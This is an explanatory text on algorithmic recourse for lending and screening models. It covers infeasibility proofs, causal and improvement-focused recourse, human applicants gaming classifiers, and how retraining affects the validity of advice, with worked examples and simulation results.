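Without running the model, a lender can sometimes tell that an applicant could reach a profile it would approve. Suppose the lender's data include 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and the applicant could reach the profiles of 30 of them. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 3 per cent of the 1,000, it refuses fewer than 30 people, so it must approve at least one of those 30 profiles. This works only if the data contain enough profiles that the applicant could reach.

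### How many people have no recourse

Kothari and colleagues applied reachable sets to three credit data sets, using only rules that hold for everyone. The table shows the share of refused applicants for whom they proved that no permitted action would lead to approval.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
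| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, boosted trees and the random forest predicted about equally well, but the share of refused applicants left without recourse was 9 percentage points higher with the forest. A lender could choose the boosted trees and lose almost no accuracy. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the forest did far better than the others, so a lender has to test its own models. The models also refuse different numbers of people, so a lower percentage without recourse does not always mean fewer people without it.

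The method of Mothilal and colleagues, which gives no proofs, found no action for 42.7 per cent of refused applicants on the same data with boosted trees, although about half of those applicants had a permitted action.

Reachable sets can prove that recourse is impossible only if every feature has a finite list of values, so an analyst has to divide continuous features such as salary into bands. They also assume that each action has definite effects, which excludes probabilistic causal models. OCEAN can prove infeasibility with continuous features, at least for forests that it can solve in seconds. For large neural networks, exact search may take too long, and running the model on a list of profiles may be the only practical choice.

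### Proofs with partial knowledge

A proof that no action works depends on the rules it assumes. Kothari and colleagues recommend rules that nobody can dispute, such as physical limits. Individual applicants usually face further limits, but these can only remove possible actions, so a proof under the shared rules still holds. A rule that is too strict, such as the plain equation v = 0.3s, can produce a false proof.

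When the analyst knows an effect only as a range, they must assume the least favourable value to guarantee that an action works, and the most favourable value to prove that no action does. When several causal graphs are possible, recourse is certainly impossible only if no action works in any of them.

Suppose that the loan applicant can get a raise of at most $5,000 and save at most $2,000 beyond what the raise adds to savings, and that people save between 20 and 40 per cent of a raise. The applicant is $25,000 short. Doing both would add 5,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $20,000 to the total at 20 per cent, which is too little, and 5,000 + 5 × 4,000 = $25,000 at 40 per cent, which is just enough. The lender therefore cannot promise approval or rule it out. If the applicant could save only $1,500 extra, the total would rise by at most $22,500 even at 40 per cent, so the lender could rule out approval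 without knowing the exact share.

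## Changing the decision and changing the outcome

The constraints described so far relate features to one another, but a lender uses its model to predict an outcome, such as whether the applicant will repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of applicants who open dummy credit-card accounts, which raises their credit scores but does not make them more likely to repay.

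Suppose the lender in the loan example adds 5,000 to an applicant's total for each card account, because people with more accounts have repaid more often. The applicant is 25,000 short, so five dummy accounts are enough. If each account has a cost of 0.01, the total cost is 0.05, compared with 0.133 for the $10,000 raise, so the integer program recommends opening the accounts. Perfect knowledge of how salary affects savings would not prevent this, because the program also needs information about which features cause repayment.

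### Causes and symptoms of the outcome

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses "gaming" for actions that change the decision but not the outcome. In its example, a hospital admits visitors whom a model classes as free of Covid, based on vaccination and symptoms. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91 per cent are free of Covid, compared with 9 per cent of the unvaccinated, and 95 per cent of infected visitors have symptoms. The trained model classes everybody without symptoms as free of Covid. Suppressing symptoms is assigned a cost of 0.1 and vaccination a cost of 0.5, so a search for the lowest-cost action recommends suppressing symptoms with cough drops, which leaves visitors as infectious as before.

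*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) had already proposed a simple rule to prevent such advice by allowing actions only on direct or indirect causes of the outcome. The rule requires no equation for the outcome, and it excludes no useful action, because acting on anything else cannot improve the outcome. To apply it in the integer program with switches, the analyst fixes the switch for card accounts at 0, as for a credit score, and the program again recommends the $10,000 raise.

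The rule also covers features that are neither causes nor symptoms. In the 2021 paper's example, an insurer charges less to insure minivans because careful drivers tend to own them, but buying a minivan does not make anyone a careful driver.

However, the rule does not determine how much the outcome improves. If the lender approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, the smallest raise that secures approval takes the applicant to that threshold, where default is as likely as repayment. The 2021 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the features predict the outcome perfectly.

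### Requiring a better outcome

Improvement-focused causal recourse, the method in the 2022 paper, keeps the cost function of minimal interventions but replaces the condition on the decision:

minimise cost(A; x)

subject to P(good outcome | x, A) ≥ γ,

where the user chooses γ, for example 0.95. König and colleagues deliberately leave out any requirement that the model approve. If improvement already leads to approval, the requirement adds nothing, and if not, it would withhold a real improvement merely because the model fails to recognise it.

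The method has two versions, which need different amounts of causal knowledge. One uses all the structural equations, including the one for the outcome. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so this version computes the noise terms once for each possible outcome and weights the results by the model's probabilities. The other version needs only a causal graph that includes the outcome, with no hidden common causes. It averages over similar people, as one of Karimi and colleagues' methods does.

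In the Covid example, the version with only the graph gives vaccination a 91 per cent chance of success for an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, which is the average for everyone. The equations imply that the 9 per cent of people who stay healthy without the vaccine would fall ill if vaccinated. A visitor with symptoms is almost certainly not one of these people, so the chance of success rises to 99.5 per cent.

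The improvement requirement also gives a guarantee about the later decision. Let η be the probability that the model approves people who have acted, and t its approval threshold. If the model is still accurate, its average score for these people equals γ. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so

γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With t = 0.5, the probability of approval is at least 90 per cent when γ = 0.95 and at least 50 per cent when γ = 0.75.

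In the version with only the graph, an optimal ordinary model stays accurate on average, provided that the new profiles lie where it has data. The version with full equations needs a special model that also takes the person's old profile and action into account. Suppose that a cause affects the outcome and the outcome affects a symptom, and that at each step the value rises by 1 with probability one half, up to a maximum of 2. A person whose cause is 0 and whose symptom is 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so raising the cause to 1 raises the outcome to 2 for certain. An ordinary model sees only the new values, 1 and 2, and gives an outcome of 2 a probability of two thirds. (The paper gives one half.)

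### What the requirement changed in simulations

König and colleagues compared their method with causal recourse, which aims only to change the decision, in four simulated settings with known equations. The table shows results for the versions with full equations and a target of 95 per cent. "Other models" are models retrained on the same data with similar accuracy.

| Setting | Good outcome, causal recourse | Good outcome, improvement-focused | Other models approve, causal recourse | Other models approve, improvement-focused | Cost, causal recourse | Cost, improvement-focused |
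|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 49% | 95% | 67% | 99% | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Three features, one a symptom | 23% | 96% | 73% | 98% | 2.18 | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 98% | 66% | 98% | 0.11 | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% | 95% | 99% | 95% | 0.54 | 1.97 |

The original model approved everyone who followed causal recourse and at least 95 per cent of those who followed the improvement-focused advice. In the programming setting, causal recourse recommended adding activity to profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience. The hundredfold difference in cost depends on values the researchers assigned, such as 0.0001 for each extra code submission.

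Even when every feature was a cause of the outcome, only about half of the people who followed causal recourse had a good outcome, because the advised changes only moved them to near the threshold. In the Covid setting, nearly all the other models also admitted people who had only treated their symptoms, so agreement among models trained on the same data is not enough to show that advice is sound.

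The simulations assume correct causal knowledge, which a lender is unlikely to have. *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn which actions work, using delayed feedback on whether past advice improved people's outcomes. In its experiments, more people received advice that improved their outcomes than with existing methods. For loans, the feedback could take years to arrive.

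### Retraining on the people who acted

Advice can change the data on which a lender later trains its model. In the Covid example, König and colleagues retrained the model on 2,000 original records and 2,000 records of visitors after the advice. Symptoms had become a poor guide to infection, so the new model also required vaccination. Cough drops then changed the decision only for visitors who already had the vaccine, about 13 per cent of those who had needed the advice.

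*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without hidden common causes, retraining can invalidate advice in only two ways. In the first, the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome. In the second, the decision or the advice depends on such an effect, which can invalidate even advice to change a cause.

In the paper's example, employers look for qualified programmers, and half of the applicants have a degree. Of those with a degree, 55 per cent are qualified and all are active on GitHub. Of those without, 45 per cent are qualified, and only the qualified ones are active. The model accepts everyone who is active, so it refuses only unqualified people without a degree, and they are advised to get one. But qualification also depends on autonomy, which is not measured and which these applicants have little of, so only 18 per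 cent of them become qualified. Once the applicants who followed the advice make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of active people with degrees falls from 55 to 43 per cent. The retrained model then refuses everyone with that profile, including people who already had degrees.

Advice about causes avoids this problem if the unmeasured influences are new at the next application, or if they stay the same and enter the equations in a simple way, such as the added noise in the loan example. The researchers tested five simulated settings and one based on first-year college grades. A third of the new training data came from people who had acted. In the college setting, approval after retraining fell by nearly 80 per cent for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. It did not fall in any setting for improvement-focused advice. The experiment shows how badly gaming can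 fail, but the researchers set the costs to make changing an effect more attractive, so it does not measure how often people would choose gaming.

### Changing the model instead of the advice

A lender could also keep giving advice that raises the score and change the model in response. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* studies this approach with linear equations. If a is the list of actions, then

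change in features = Gₓᵀa and change in outcome = G_yᵀa.

Gₓ holds the total effect of each action on each feature, like the interaction matrix in OrdCE. G_y holds the effect of each action on the outcome, which would be 0 for dummy accounts. The recommended action maximises the gain in score minus the cost aᵀCa / κ, where C is a table of costs and a larger κ makes acting easier. The solution is

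a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gₓw,

where w holds the model's weights. In the loan example without card accounts, Gₓw is 2.5 for salary and 5 for savings, the points gained per dollar once savings have followed salary. Because the cost is squared, the best plan spreads the effort over both. If cost is the squared share of each present value, the lowest-cost way to gain 25,000 points is a raise of $6,923 and $1,538 of extra savings.

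The formula contains neither x nor G_y, so everyone gets the same advice, however far they are from approval and whether or not it improves their chance of repaying. If dummy accounts have a positive weight in the model, the advice still includes them. The lender can correct this only by retraining, which means shifting every record and outcome by the predicted changes, refitting the model and repeating until the weights stop changing.

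This correction depends on the paper's model having no constant term. In an ordinary regression with a constant term, moving all the records by the same amount does not change the slopes, so retraining would adjust only that term and dummy accounts would keep their weight.

The researchers used simulated loan data and records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. Full retraining converged within a few rounds on the Taiwan data, but on the loan data it failed to converge when κ was 5 or more. Their theorem guarantees convergence only for κ below about 10⁻⁸. The converged model had a lower loss on the shifted data than a model that ignored the advice, and its advantage grew with κ. It was also close to the best model that a long search found.

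These results are weak evidence of less gaming, which the researchers did not measure directly. They calculated outcomes from the features instead of observing whether people repaid. As printed, both outcome scores also seem to be reversed, since the loan score falls as income and savings rise, and the credit-card score is the probability of default.

### Limits that differ from person to person

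Knowing that income causes repayment does not help an applicant who cannot earn more. Budde and colleagues propose asking people about their limits before searching for a recommendation. People can mark the features they cannot change, then rank the rest by difficulty or score each one. The group's trained network, iCARMA, uses these answers to set its personal masks and cost weights. If people are asked only afterwards, the first recommendation may be impossible for them to follow, and repeated rounds of feedback take effort and may reveal private information.

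The experiments used simulated answers, so they show how limits affect the search but not what real applicants would say. Having fewer changeable features left many more people without a valid and plausible action but added little to the cost for the rest. In the exact search, the average cost among people who received valid advice rose from 0.057 with four changeable features to 0.077 with one.

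Rankings did not reduce the share of people with a valid action, because they don't rule out any action. But they lowered the share of iCARMA's recommendations that were plausible from 88.6 per cent to between 53 and 63 per cent, and slightly raised the cost. With rankings, the exact search, which had to return a plausible profile, still recommended that between 39 and 49 per cent of people change their least preferred feature, compared with 61 per cent without rankings.

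Accounting for what each person can change can also reveal unequal treatment. In one simulation, race affected no other feature, but most white people could change their income and savings, while most others could change only the amount and duration of the loan. As a result, non-white applicants received more demanding and less plausible recommendations. An audit that assumed everyone had the same options would have missed this gap.

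Budde and colleagues required only that the decision change. Requiring a better outcome would limit the advice to causes of the outcome that the person can change, so someone who can change only symptoms would get no advice.

### When the applicant wants only the approval

A person who needs a loan this month may not care whether the advice makes them more likely to repay, and gaming the model is often much easier than becoming more likely to repay. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also recommend a separate explanation for people who think the decision is wrong. For example, if someone is refused entry to an event because the model links their country of origin to Covid, they need to know this to contest the decision, and they would not learn it from advice to get vaccinated.

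They reply that applicants who want only the approval cannot rely on gaming. A lender that promises to honour advice on gaming its model commits itself to wrong decisions. Without that promise, the advice may stop working when the lender retrains the model, wasting the applicant's effort. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, add that a lender who expects gaming can set a stricter threshold in advance. The same people then get loans, but some have to do extra work to qualify.

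This reply is stronger against a lender's policy than against one person's choice. A single applicant's dummy accounts barely affect the training data, and an applicant who gets the loan before the lender retrains has succeeded. In the Covid retraining, by contrast, half of the records came from people who had acted.

An applicant who follows the advice and gets the loan may then default, which harms them as well as the lender. Suppose an applicant has a 10 per cent chance of repaying, so that a refusal is wrong one time in ten. If they game the model, the approval is wrong nine times in ten. Even if the advice truly raises their chance of repaying to the 50 per cent threshold, the approval is wrong half the time. Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice that only gets people to the threshold increases the errors of an optimal model, whether people game the model or truly improve. Improvement-focused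 advice with γ = 0.95, which aims for a 95 per cent chance of repaying, would reduce the error rate for this applicant to 5 per cent, though they would have to do more to get the loan.
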